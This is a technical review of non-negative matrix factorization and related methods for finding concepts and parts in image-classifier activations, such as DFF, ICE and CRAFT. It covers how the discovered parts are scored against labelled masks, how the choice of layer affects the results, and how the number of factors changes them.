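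The objection is much stronger against methods that use the whole feature map as one row. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), which groups images with similar activations in a layer, first summarizes each channel over the grid, as CRAFT does, so that an animal's location does not matter. Otherwise, each combination of channel and position would be a separate column, and the same animal in two places would show up in different columns.

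*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this effect for concept activation vectors, which come from training a linear classifier to separate images that show a concept from images that don't. In the paper's convolutional networks, each vector has a weight for every channel at every position. When all the striped objects in the example images were on the left, the largest weights were on the left too. When the objects could be anywhere, the weights were, on average, spread evenly over the grid. A row of W in ICE has only one weight per channel, so it cannot depend on position in this way.

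Averaging also does not fully remove position effects from the channels, as the experiment with the 49 cells shows. CRAFT's cropping probably helps more. When a patch of grass from the top of a photograph is enlarged to fill the input, the padding surrounds the patch instead of the photograph, and most clues to where the patch came from are gone. Cropping does not remove differences in distance and texture.

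Two overlapping windows from a larger photograph can test the claim about grass if they are shifted by a whole number of grid steps, so that the same lawn falls near the top of one and near the bottom of the other. With W fixed, the grass factor's heat map should move with the lawn. If the lawn's coefficients move to another factor instead, position or the changed surroundings matter. Repeating the test with a different type of padding helps distinguish these two explanations, though a network trained with zero padding may respond oddly to the change.

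This test is worth running in the layer that ICE uses. For a 224-pixel image, the last ResNet-50 grid has 7 × 7 positions, and 24 of the 49 are on its edge. Fel and colleagues are therefore wrong that ICE separates the two patches by construction, but it could still separate them in a particular network.

### Rare parts and unbalanced sets

The squared error is a sum over positions, so a pattern's weight in it is proportional to the number of positions the pattern covers and to the square of its strength there. Suppose 100 photographs of cars contain three patterns that share no channels and never occur at the same position.

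| Pattern | Positions | Strength (length of the row) | Error if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodywork | 4,000 | 3 | 36,000 |
| Wheels | 400 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Sky | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |

With two factors, the best solution describes the bodywork and the wheels and leaves out the sky, because the wheels produce much stronger activations even though they cover only a twentieth of the sky's area. If only half of the photographs show wheels, the error for leaving them out falls to 5,000, and the best solution uses the second factor for the sky instead. The wheels then have no heat map, even though they are just as clear in the photographs that show them.

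Giving more weight to the photographs with wheels has a limited effect, because it also gives more weight to the sky in them. If the sky is spread evenly over all the photographs, each photograph with wheels has to count more than four times as much as the others before the wheels get their own factor back. Rescaling every row to the same length would make matters worse, because the wheels would then count for 400 and the sky for 8,000, even if every photograph showed wheels. Cropping around the wheels or allowing a third factor works better.

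Real patterns overlap, so the trade-off is rarely this clear, but it also applies to whole collections. The classes that Collins and colleagues used from PASCAL-Part, a dataset with labelled parts, contain between 104 and 675 images. Stacking them all would give the largest class about six times as many rows as the smallest if the images were the same size. Doubling the width and height of a photograph also quadruples its number of positions and so roughly quadruples its influence on W. Sampling the same number of positions from each class, or from each image, removes this imbalance.

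Fel and colleagues caution that CRAFT needs enough examples of a class. Cutting hundreds of crops from ten photographs would not meet this need, because the crops would add rows to the matrix but still show the same ten objects.

### Backgrounds that come with the object

For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found six factors that seem to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the engine and the blade are parts of the saw. The factors describe the photographs reasonably well, since people often use chain saws outdoors on trees, but it would be a mistake to assume that each factor is a part of the object.

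When the object and its background always appear together, NMF may not separate them. In a set of boats on water, the boat factor can include some of the water pattern, just as the wheel factor could include some of the bodywork pattern in the earlier example. Adding photographs of boats on trailers would help to separate the two, but adding photographs of empty water would not, because the set already has plenty of positions that show only water.

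Changing the images won't help NMF separate two concepts that the network doesn't distinguish. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and compared the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle". When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely in training, the two vectors showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangles occurred only together, they were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept. If a network's channels respond identically to two things, the rows of A for those things point in the same direction, so NMF has no basis for assigning them to different factors.

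The intermediate case, with triangles as the only red shapes, produced a misleading explanation. The network appeared to use redness to recognize striped triangles. But it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, and Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it probably did not rely on colour. The same could happen with a factor that combines a boat with some of the water around it. Its effect on the score for "boat" might come entirely from the boat, but a reader who saw the water highlighted in the heat map could conclude that the network depends on water. Applying the factor to pictures of boats on trailers and of empty water shows which of the two it responds to, and comparing the network's scores on those pictures shows whether the water matters to the prediction.

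## How well do the factors match labelled objects and parts?

Some image collections come with masks, which are regions that people have drawn around objects and their parts. Comparing a factor's heat maps with these masks measures how well the factor matches a part such as a head or wheel, which would otherwise be judged by eye. Collins and colleagues did this for DFF in 2018, using the masks to score the factors but not to compute them.

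### From heat maps to a score

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0% for regions that don't overlap to 100% for identical regions.

To score a factor, Collins and colleagues mark every pixel where its enlarged heat map reaches the 75th percentile for the whole set of images. They then compute how much of each labelled part the marked area covers:

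coverage = (marked pixels on the part, over all images) / (all pixels of the part, over all images)

The factor is given the name of every part it covers more than half of. Those parts are merged into one region, and its IoU with the area the factor marks is computed, again by adding up the pixels of all the images before dividing, so images in which the object is large count for more.

Suppose a set has 1,000 positions, so a factor marks 250 of them, including 60 of the 80 head positions, 110 of the 150 torso positions and 20 of the 60 leg positions. The factor covers 75% of the head, 73% of the torso and 33% of the legs, so it is called "head/torso". The head and torso together have 230 positions, of which 170 are marked, giving an IoU of 170/310, or 55%. The factor's IoU would be 38% with the torso alone and 22% with the head alone.

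This procedure favours the method, because it uses the same labels to name a factor and to score it. A factor that mixes the head with the torso gets a name that fits the mixture. Two factors can also get nearly the same name. When Collins and colleagues computed three factors for photographs of cats, one matched "eye/head/neck/nose" and another "ear/eye/head/neck/nose". Choosing the names on half of the images and scoring them on the other half would guard against chance matches, but mixed factors would still get combined names.

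The threshold has the opposite effect. It marks about a quarter of the total area, so a part that fills a twentieth of the total can't score above 20%, even if the factor is strongest exactly there, and an object that fills half can't score above 50%.

### Three experiments from 2018

Collins and colleagues picked five of the 38 image sets in iCoseg and compared DFF, using a single factor, with earlier methods for outlining the object that the images in each set share. The refined scores use the conditional random field described earlier, which adjusts the outlines to the photograph's pixels.

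| Image set | DFF, IoU (%) | DFF refined, IoU (%) | Best earlier method, IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Gymnast | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

Collins and colleagues call their results "comparable" with the earlier ones. This is fair for the elephants and the pyramids, but the refined scores are 32 to 42 points lower on the other three sets. The earlier methods were built for this task, and one had learned from labelled masks. Only one earlier method has a score on all five sets. It used no labelled masks, and refined DFF scored higher than it on three sets and lower on two. Refinement added 9 to 13 points on every set.

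Collins and colleagues drew their own masks for parts. With four factors, the IoU was 52% for the pyramids, 37% for the animals and 12% for the people in the photographs from the report's opening example. The heat maps for people are easy to recognize by eye, but people take up little of each picture.

The next experiment used PASCAL VOC 2007, whose photographs often contain several objects of different classes. Collins and colleagues factorized each of its 20 classes separately, using one factor, and fitted a box around the largest connected region of each heat map. A box counted as correct if its IoU with a labelled box was above 50%. On average, 42.87% of the boxes were correct, or 43.51% with refinement. The best earlier method, which applied k-means to network activations, got 41.97% right.

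Collins and colleagues present this as exceeding the state of the art at the time, but the margin was small and varied by class. Without refinement, DFF was better than that method on eight classes, worse on eleven and level on one. Its higher average comes from large gains on dogs, dining tables and cows. It found 79% of the cats but only 10% of the bottles and 4% of the chairs. A rule that marks a quarter of the total area is poorly suited to small or cluttered objects.

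The last experiment compared DFF with models trained on labelled parts. It used the cows and horses in PASCAL-Part, with three factors per class. Collins and colleagues named the factors from the heat maps of five images out of about 140, which is fairer than choosing names from all the labels. However, they already knew which three labels they needed, and the number of factors matched the number of labels.

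| Part | DFF refined, IoU (%) | Best supervised model, IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow, head | 45.20 | 41.55 |
| Cow, neck and torso | 58.87 | 60.98 |
| Cow, legs | 24.60 | 30.98 |
| Horse, head | 31.05 | 47.21 |
| Horse, neck and torso | 53.18 | 66.74 |
| Horse, legs | 28.81 | 38.18 |

DFF's score for cow heads is impressive for a method that finds its factors without part labels, and its score for the neck and torso is close to the supervised model's. On horses, it scores clearly lower than the supervised model, by 9 to 16 points. The experiment better supports another of the paper's claims, that DFF can speed up labelling, because someone who names three factors after looking at five pictures gets rough part masks for all 140.

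### Why a recognizable factor can score badly

On a coarse grid with 16-pixel patches, a leg 10 pixels wide is narrower than one patch, so its heat map spills over both edges. Collins and colleagues found that one factor for aeroplanes consistently located the wheels but had a low IoU, which they attributed to the coarse heat map. Their threshold also lowers the IoU. If the wheels cover 1% of the total area, that threshold prevents any factor from having an IoU above 4% with them, however fine the grid.

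A factor may also describe the background. This sharply lowers the object's score when there is only one factor, but when there are several, the others can still describe the object. Among the four factors for the Statue of Liberty, the one with the highest IoU, 44%, matched the background.

Factors can also divide an object more finely than the labels do. Two of the three factors for motorbikes matched "wheel", with IoUs of 30% and 29%. In the heat maps, one marks the top of the wheel and the other marks the bottom. A perfect mask of the top half would have an IoU of only 50% with the whole wheel. Adding factors makes such splits more common.

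### Later tests of DFF

Other researchers soon used DFF as a baseline for methods that train a network specifically to find parts. *SCOPS* (2019), by Hung and colleagues, evaluated parts with landmarks such as the eyes and nose instead of masks, predicting the landmarks from the centres of the discovered parts. With eight parts, the average error on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, was 31.30% for DFF and 15.01% for the new method. On AFLW, another set of faces, the errors were closer, at 20.42% for DFF and 16.54% for the new method.

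Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) showed in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* that this measure is a poor test of how well a method finds parts. On the CUB bird photographs, they tested an imaginary method that was given the exact position of the throat and nothing else. Its error over the whole dataset was 12.1%, compared with 12.6% for *SCOPS*. A method with one good part and several random ones could therefore have matched the best method. DFF had errors of about 22% on three subsets of CUB, roughly the same as those of a method given only the average position of the bird's landmarks.

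Choudhury and colleagues also had an objection to IoU, which requires each discovered part to line up with a labelled one. They proposed two measures for comparing the whole division of an image with the labels:

- Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much a pixel's discovered part reveals about its labelled part.
- The adjusted Rand index (ARI) considers pairs of pixels and checks whether both divisions put the pair together or both keep it apart. It is adjusted so that a random division scores about zero.

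Neither NMI nor ARI requires the discovered parts to have names or to match the labelled parts in number, but both still penalize dividing a labelled part into smaller ones. Suppose an object has two labelled parts of equal size, and a method finds one exactly but cuts the other into two equal pieces. Its NMI is 80% with the usual normalization and its ARI is 75%, although every labelled boundary is in the right place.

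On ten classes of PASCAL-Part with four parts each, Choudhury and colleagues obtained an average NMI of 14.8% for DFF, 37.8% for k-means and 39.8% for their own method. The average ARI scores were 31.4%, 66.6% and 68.7%. On both measures, k-means scored more than twice as high as DFF, the NMF method.

The comparison is uneven because k-means received only the object's pixels, while DFF also had to separate the object from the background. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that separating the object and dividing it into parts at the same time harms both. Their results on CUB support this explanation. When they scored only the landmarks on the birds, DFF had an NMI of 32.4% and an ARI of 14.3%, while k-means on activations from the convolutional network VGG-19 had 34.9% and 14.7%. This gap is small, so most of k-means' large advantage on PASCAL-Part probably comes from being given only the object's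 pixels. Running NMF on the object's positions alone would test this directly.

### Part discovery in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent methods start from DINO or its successors, which are vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Its output therefore resembles a feature map, but it can contain negative values.

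Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, hide most of an image's patches and train a network to restore them from a few part descriptions. Each description has to capture what its region looks like, which pushes the regions towards the shapes of actual parts. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, find parts without training a network. They cut the object into small regions along edges in the photograph, average the transformer's output over each region and group the averages with k-means.

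Neither paper reruns DFF, and Xia and colleagues mention it only as early work with rough masks. But both papers repeat the CUB scores that Choudhury and colleagues obtained for their own method, so the tables can be combined using those shared scores. All the scores below are for four parts and include the background.

| Method | Main ingredients | NMI (%) | ARI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFF, as run by Choudhury and colleagues | NMF on a convolutional network | 25.9 | 12.4 |
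| Choudhury and colleagues | a network trained on bird photographs with object masks | 43.5 | 19.6 |
| Amir and colleagues (2021) | clustering of DINO patches | 31.2 | 11.2 |
| The same, with better object masks | clustering of DINOv2 patches | 39.8 | 17.9 |
| Rawlekar and colleagues | clustering of DINOv2 features over regions, with object masks | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | a network trained without labels on top of a transformer | 58.9 | 33.7 |

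DFF is no longer competitive for finding bird parts. The best method in the table scores more than twice as high on both measures. It is much less clear how much of the gap is due to NMF itself, because the newer methods also changed the network, the object masks and the training. Clustering DINO patches without the better masks gives a higher NMI than DFF but a slightly lower ARI. A fair test would apply NMF, or semi-NMF where values are negative, to the same features and masks as the clustering methods. The main comparisons in these papers and in two others from 2026 don't include such a test.

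Coarse grids remain a problem for transformers. Rawlekar and colleagues found that 21.9% of 26,459 patches on objects contain more than one labelled part. Patches closer to a boundary between parts tend to have features that belong less clearly to one part, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. Switching from patches to regions that follow image edges raised the NMI on CUB from 32.8% to 53.9%. As with DFF's refinement, the sharper outlines come from the photograph, not the network.

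Yang, Neskovic and colleagues (2026), in *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers*, build the search for parts into the transformer. Image patches can exchange information only through a small number of extra units called registers, many of which come to specialize in a region. When scoring the registers on PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with labelled parts, they allow several registers to match the same labelled part. The average IoU was 41.1% with 12 registers, 46.9% with 33 and 48.8% with 192.

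Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 12 points over the strongest earlier method across five datasets, using 192 registers against the earlier method's 33 units. The gain is still 9.8 points when both methods use 33 units. Many-to-one matching rewards extra regions, much as DFF's scoring rewards combined names. ARI, which penalizes splitting, fell from 22.0% with 12 registers to 19.6% with 192.

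In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing methods for explaining a network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which belong to the same family of factorizations as NMF, and several methods based on prototypes (learned reference vectors for parts) on the same frozen DINOv2 features. Three kinds of sparse autoencoder had average IoUs of 20.5% to 25.0% on PartImageNet, while the new method, which assigns every position to exactly one concept, reached 35.9%. Yang and colleagues used a different scoring procedure, so their scores can't be used to rank their methods against these. The results do show that a method can describe activations well and still match labelled parts poorly, even with a modern network.

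Higher scores do not always mean better parts, either. When Xia and colleagues removed the part of their training objective that keeps the parts distinct, the NMI on PartImageNet with eight parts rose from 33.5% to 55.7% and the ARI from 65.1% to 76.5%. In some cases, the resulting model outlined the whole object instead of dividing it into parts. It scored better because both measures increase when the object is cleanly separated from the background, which makes up much of each image.

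The two measures can also disagree. On a version of PartImageNet with 50 parts, Rawlekar and colleagues' method scored higher than the clustering of patches on ARI (65.4% against 60.0%) but lower on NMI (30.1% against 40.4%). They attribute the lower NMI to the measure giving higher scores for many small, pure regions. That may be right, but they call the drop slight, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of ten points.

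### What an overlap score can show about a network

If a factor's heat maps closely match cows' heads in images that weren't used to name it, the layer's activations distinguish heads from most of what surrounds them. NMF doesn't use the labels, so the match is better evidence of this than a classifier trained to find heads, which may pick up a faint signal that hardly affects the activations. The match also shows that one direction in channel space captures much of the distinction.

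Some of the overlap may have simpler causes. Objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a fixed blob in the centre would match many of them to some extent. Sky is often blue, so a factor could find it from colour alone. Comparing the factors' scores with those of a central blob, and with those of factors from an untrained copy of the network, would show how much of the overlap depends on what the network has learned.

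A high score also does not show whether the network uses the part. A layer may represent cows' heads clearly while the classifier relies on the grass. Pardyl and colleagues say their own concepts "do not by themselves establish" that a model's predictions are causally grounded. Testing whether the network uses a part requires changing the activations or the image and observing the output.

A low score is even harder to interpret, because the labels reflect how people chose to divide the object. For example, one of the four factors for the gymnast marked her beam, which is a sensible thing to find in those photographs. But it appears in the results as "background" with an IoU of 14%, because the beam is only a small part of everything that isn't the gymnast.

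Coverage is more informative when reported with precision, the share of the marked area that lies on the part. A factor that marks exactly the top half of every wheel has 100% precision and 50% coverage, while a blob that contains every wheel and an equal area of road has 50% precision and 100% coverage. Both have an IoU of 50%, but the first factor is more specific than the label, and the second may be either a wheel factor on a coarse grid or a factor for wheels and road together. Looking at the heat maps or repeating the factorization on enlarged photographs can help to distinguish these two explanations of the blob.

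## How does the choice of layer change what is found?

Earlier layers have finer grids, so their heat maps can locate things more precisely, but their factors are less likely to correspond to recognizable things. For example, a wheel that looks like a shapeless blob in one layer's heat map may have a clearer outline in an earlier layer's. However, the earlier layer may have no factor for wheels, only factors for dark curves or grey surfaces.

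### Grid size and context

VGG-19, the network used for most of the DFF heat maps, has five blocks of convolutional layers and halves the width of the grid after each block. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer in each block has the following size.

| Block | Grid | Pixels per position | Channels | Width of the area that can affect a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 64 | 5 pixels |
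| 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 128 | 14 pixels |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 256 | 48 pixels |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 512 | 116 pixels |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 512 | 252 pixels |

ResNet-50 halves the grid's width and height once more. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels and 7 × 7 positions, spaced 32 pixels apart. A head 48 pixels wide covers about nine positions in the last layer of VGG-19, but only about two in the last layer of ResNet-50.

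The last column of the table shows how much context each position can include. In block 5, a position near the middle of the grid can depend on every pixel in the image, though distant pixels usually have much less influence than near ones. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, argue that maps based on this full area often overestimate the region that matters. Like Collins and colleagues, they enlarge the grid to the size of the image instead.

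### From colours to parts

Deeper layers distinguish objects better and can still distinguish simpler properties such as colour. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trained linear classifiers to recognize concepts from the activations at each layer and tested them on held-out images. Accuracy rose in the deeper layers for objects and other abstract concepts, and was high throughout the network for colours.

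Even when a classifier can read colour from a deep layer, the signal may be too faint for NMF to give it its own factor. *Cluster Paths* (2025), which records an image's cluster at each of several layers, reports a result that is consistent with this. Pictures of blond people in warm-coloured scenes and pictures of people with platinum or high-contrast hair fell into different clusters at the first of these layers, but into the same clusters at all the later ones.

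Rocchi and colleagues compared the four stages of ResNet-50 by training a separate sparse autoencoder on each. The first two stages mostly yielded edges, colours and textures. The fourth best matched the concepts of a concept bottleneck model, on both bird photographs and ImageNet. Because they averaged the activations over the spatial grid first, the grid's coarseness could not affect the comparison, which shows what the stages represent but not how precisely they locate it.

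Using a deep layer is not enough to find parts. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights, the main concepts for "chain saw" mostly reflected colour.

A middle layer can match labelled parts better than the deepest one. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) used k-means to group activations at three depths, using photographs of vehicles with labelled parts. Clusters from the middle layer were closest in size to the labelled parts, while those from the earlier layer covered smaller regions and those from the deeper layer covered larger ones. If the labels had marked whole wheels and doors instead of smaller details, the deeper layer might have matched them best.

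### How DFF compared layers and networks

In 2018, Collins and colleagues compared layers of VGG-19 on their five iCoseg image sets. For each layer and number of factors, they averaged the factors' IoU with their best-matching labelled parts, excluding the background. They found a clear gap in scores between blocks, which they attribute to deeper features capturing more semantic concepts. Within a block, the scores did not strictly follow the order of the layers.

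All layers in a block have the same grid, so comparing them shows the effect of depth at a fixed resolution. In block 5, the width of the image area that can affect a position grows from 156 pixels at the first layer to 252 at the fourth, but later layers were not always better. Someone using VGG-19 should therefore choose the block carefully and worry less about the exact layer within it.

Collins and colleagues also compared the deepest convolutional layers of five networks. The four VGG networks scored about the same, but ResNet-101 scored distinctly lower. The researchers don't explain why.

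The coarser grid could be responsible, since ResNet-101 also ends with one position per 32 pixels. Suppose a square head is 48 pixels wide and its top left corner falls on a corner of the grid. Nine patches, each 16 pixels wide, cover the head exactly. With patches 32 pixels wide, the best possible IoU is only 62%, which comes from marking three.

This explanation is a conjecture, because Collins and colleagues did not vary the grid separately from the network. Studies of a related task give it some support. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) located objects using maps of the evidence for a class. It removed the last few layers of several networks, which left grids of 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 positions, and found that the networks located objects better when the final grid was finer.

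*Dilated Residual Networks* (2017) tested ResNets redesigned to keep a finer grid. The redesigned networks located objects better than ordinary ResNets with the same number of layers, and one with 26 layers beat the ordinary ResNet-101. The ordinary networks' localization error fell from 61.5% with 18 layers to 54.6% with 101, so depth by itself did no harm. But both studies measured how well a box fitted a whole object, not how well NMF factors matched its parts.

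Two other explanations are possible. First, the last layer of a deeper network may contain mainly high-level body concepts, which would match labels for smaller parts poorly even on a fine grid. *MACE* (2020), which trains an additional network to extract concepts, suggests this for a ResNet, where it found more concepts for heads and bodies than in a VGG network. Second, ResNet-101 gives NMF fewer rows of data per image. Five photographs 224 pixels wide give 245 rows with 2,048 columns, compared with 980 rows and 512 columns for VGG-19.

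One could test the grid explanation by averaging VGG-19's activations over 2 × 2 blocks of positions before factorizing them. This gives VGG-19 a 7 × 7 grid without changing the network. If its IoU fell to ResNet-101's level, the coarse grid would be enough to explain the difference, although the averaging also reduces the number of rows.

### The case for the last layer and the case against

Zhang and colleagues use the last convolutional layer for ICE. They assume it is the most suitable layer and do not compare it with others. They reason that deeper layers represent concepts instead of edges and textures. They also note that many networks only average this layer's output and then apply a linear classifier, so a factor's effect on a class's score is the same in every image. The effect of a factor from an earlier layer can vary between images, so ICE can only estimate its average.

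Fel and colleagues reply that different concepts may already have merged by the final layer. A classifier has to separate the classes by that point, which encourages it to give all images of a class similar activations. This can remove differences between the things that identify the class.

For example, suppose wheels produce the activations (3, 0, 1) in one layer and asphalt produces (0, 3, 1). The next layer has two channels. One adds the first two activations and the other copies the third, so wheels and asphalt both produce (3, 1). NMF can separate them in the earlier layer but not in the later one, whatever the number of factors.

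In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) found a similar case in VGG-16 for the class "tow truck". The eighth convolutional layer had separate concepts for wheels and asphalt, while the ninth had a concept that looked like a wheel on the road. They used clustering instead of NMF, so the merging is not peculiar to NMF.

The merging is only partial, though. ICE finds several distinct factors per class in the last layer, which would be impossible if all the activations for a class pointed in the same direction. The two arguments also concern different goals. The last layer makes a factor's influence on the score easy to calculate, while an earlier layer may show more clearly what the factor consists of.

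### How CRAFT splits a factor

CRAFT starts at a deep layer and returns to an earlier one only for factors that are hard to understand. For factor j, it finds the 90th percentile λⱼ of the coefficients in column j of H and keeps the crops for which

Hᵢⱼ > λⱼ

CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which a factor is strongest and passes them through the network again, stopping at an earlier layer. It then averages each channel over the grid and applies NMF to the result. The user looks at the crops with the highest coefficients on each new factor and interprets the new factors as sub-concepts of the original one.

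If the first factorization uses 2,000 crops, the second uses 200, one for each row of its matrix. Moving back one stage in ResNet-50 reduces the number of columns from 2,048 to 1,024. The user can repeat the step at a still earlier layer, but each repetition leaves a tenth as many crops.

Fel and colleagues point out that factorizing a single class is already a step of this kind. The images have the same class at the output, and factorizing the activations of an earlier layer is a way to find the different things the images contain.

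The 10% threshold is arbitrary. If only 2% of the crops contain the concept, most of the selected crops show something else, and their factors may be mostly unrelated to the concept. If 40% contain it, the strongest 10% may all show one variety, such as large wheels seen from the side. It would be sensible to inspect the weakest of the selected crops, then lower the percentage if they don't show the concept or raise it if they do.

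A sub-concept is also not necessarily part of the concept, because the second factorization describes everything in the selected crops at the earlier layer. If the crops show wheels on a road with grass beside it, one new factor may stand for grass, even if the original factor does not depend on grass. Kowal and colleagues make the related criticism that CRAFT does not measure how much a sub-concept contributes to the concept above it.

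### Are the sub-concepts clearer to people?

Fel and colleagues tested this step with 73 unpaid volunteers, 36 who worked in machine learning and 37 who had no expertise in it. All of them took part in both experiments.

In the first experiment, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the intruder, the one crop from a different concept. Each person completed 15 trials with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. In the second experiment, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups suited it better. Each person made 15 such choices.

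| Result | Machine learning experts | Others | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% | 20% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% | 20% |
| Preferred the sub-concept's group | 76.1% | 75.0% | 50% |

The success rates in the first experiment show that both concepts and sub-concepts were fairly coherent. Splitting concepts improved the rates only slightly, by 4.6 percentage points for experts (p = 0.18) and 5.9 for non-experts (p = 0.043). Only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but since the two groups improved by similar amounts, this is weak evidence that splitting helps non-experts more.

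The preference for sub-concepts was much clearer in the second experiment, with p < 0.001 in both groups. But a smaller group of similar crops often seems to suit one of its members better than a larger, more varied group does, so splitting the concept again at the same layer might have produced a similar preference.

Neither experiment included such a control, so the results support splitting concepts but don't show that the earlier layer was responsible. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of sub-concepts from the earlier and original layers, computed from the same crops.

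### Making the factors of different layers fit together

If two layers are factorized separately, their factors may not correspond. The rows of W cannot be compared directly between layers, because the columns represent different channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a way to make the earlier layer's factors compatible with the later layer's, so that the earlier factors combine naturally into the later ones.

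The method first factorizes the later layer into N factors. For every activation in the earlier layer, it computes an attribution to each later factor (the activation times the gradient of that factor). It splits the activation into N parts in proportion to the absolute values of these attributions. The parts form a new matrix, which has N × C columns if the earlier layer has C channels. The method applies NMF to this matrix, then adds up the N weights for each original channel to get a factorization of the original activations.

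For example, suppose a fur channel has an activation of 6 at two positions, one on a dog and one on a cat, and the later layer has a dog factor and a cat factor.

| Position | Original activation | Attribution to dog, cat | Activation after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the dog | 6 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| On the cat | 6 | 0, 3 | 0, 6 |

A single factor reproduces the original activations exactly, but the split activations require two. NMF can use (4, 2) for the dog's fur and (0, 6) for the cat's. Summing the parts of each factor gives both a weight of 6 on the fur channel. The two factors then have different heat maps but the same direction in channel space, because they differ only in how the later layer uses the fur channel.

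This helps show how the network combines features, but it is less suitable for describing what the earlier layer detects, because a reader could mistake the two factors for two kinds of fur. Taking absolute values also hides whether an effect is positive or negative. If the cat factor's attribution at the second position were −3 instead of 3, the split would be the same, even though the fur would count against the cat factor.

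Olah and colleagues were not confident that their way of formalizing compatibility was the best one, and wrote that they would not be surprised if later work superseded it. They also acknowledged evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable. In their view, attribution is well founded between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear. Between layers farther apart, several inputs can interact, and the attribution can depend on the order in which they are changed. In their experience, this did not dominate the results for high-level features, but they report no measurements of it.

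*Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) takes a different approach, factorizing several layers together with non-negativity constraints so that the neurons of all the layers share one set of latent factors. In the notation used here, the simplest version gives two layers the same coefficients:

A₁ ≈ HW₁ and A₂ ≈ HW₂

When two layers are factorized jointly with a shared H, the rows must describe the same things in both layers, such as whole images, because the grids may differ in size. Each factor then has the same strengths in both layers by construction, so the factors don't need to be matched afterwards. However, a shared H is a poor way to study merging. If wheels and asphalt are separate in the first layer and identical in the second, the joint factorization can still use two factors, so the result doesn't show that the second layer no longer distinguishes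 them.

Kowal and colleagues find concepts in each layer separately, then measure the connections between them. They compute a concept activation vector for an earlier concept from image segments that show it and from random images. They then compute how a small change to the earlier layer's activations along this vector would affect the distance between the later activations and the centre of a later concept. A decrease suggests that the earlier concept contributes to the later one. One could apply the same test to NMF factors, but it would only measure the effect of small changes, not of removing the earlier factor completely.

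### Comparing layers on one set of images

Someone choosing a layer for a particular set of photographs can compare candidates as follows.

1. **Choose the layers.** Take the last rectified output of each of the two or three deepest blocks, and add another layer from one of these blocks. This makes it possible to compare depth both with and without a change of grid. Use the same photographs at the same size throughout.

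2. **Factorize each layer in the same way.** Use the same range of k and several random starts, and set aside factors that do not recur. *Cluster Paths* used such a check on CRAFT with two starts per setting, and also measured how strongly the coefficients of different concepts were correlated, since high correlations suggest redundant factors. Divide each squared error by the sum of the squared activations, because layers differ in scale.

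3. **Separate the effect of the grid.** Average the activations of the finer layers over blocks of positions until all the grids have the same size, and factorize them again. If a finer layer loses its advantage in outlining parts, the advantage came from its resolution. If it keeps the advantage, its features are probably better suited to these parts.

4. **Match factors across layers by their heat maps.** Bring the maps to a common grid and approximate each later map as a non-negative sum of the earlier ones. A map that closely matches the sum of a wheel map and a road map may belong to a merged concept. To check, subtract one earlier factor's contribution from the activations, setting any negative results to zero, run the layers in between, and compute the later coefficients with W fixed. If they hardly change, the two factors probably just occur in the same places.

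5. **Judge the layers on new photographs.** If there are labelled parts, name the factors on one half of the images and compute their coverage, precision and IoU on the other half. Otherwise, ask someone who does not know which layer the maps come from to name the factors, and check whether the names also fit the new images.

The best layer may differ from one factor to another. In a set of car photographs, block 4 of VGG-19 might outline the wheels best, while block 5 might be the first to separate cars from lorries. One can then report the wheel factor from block 4 and the car factor from block 5, and use the test in step 4 to check whether the wheel factor contributes to the car factor.

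## How does the number of factors change what is found?

The heat maps tend to show whole objects when the number of factors, k, is small, and parts of those objects when k is larger. Changing k can also rearrange the existing factors.

### From one factor to four

Collins and colleagues increased k step by step for their photographs of a gymnast. With one factor, the heat map covers most of her body. Two factors separate her midsection from her limbs, and three separate her arms from her legs. With four, one factor marks the beam. The table lists the labels their scoring procedure gave each factor, with the IoU in brackets.

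| k | Labels of the factors |
|---|---|
| 1 | whole body (43%) |
| 2 | torso and waist (35%); arms, legs and head (20%) |
| 3 | torso and waist (38%); arms and head (22%); legs (33%) |
| 4 | torso and waist (40%); torso, arms and head (33%); legs (37%); background, in fact the beam (14%) |

On their project page, Collins and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy in which the body splits into limbs and midsection, and the limbs split into arms and legs. The first three rows fit that description, but the fourth does not. Its new factor covers the beam, which is not part of the gymnast, and the factor for her arms and head now also covers most of her torso.

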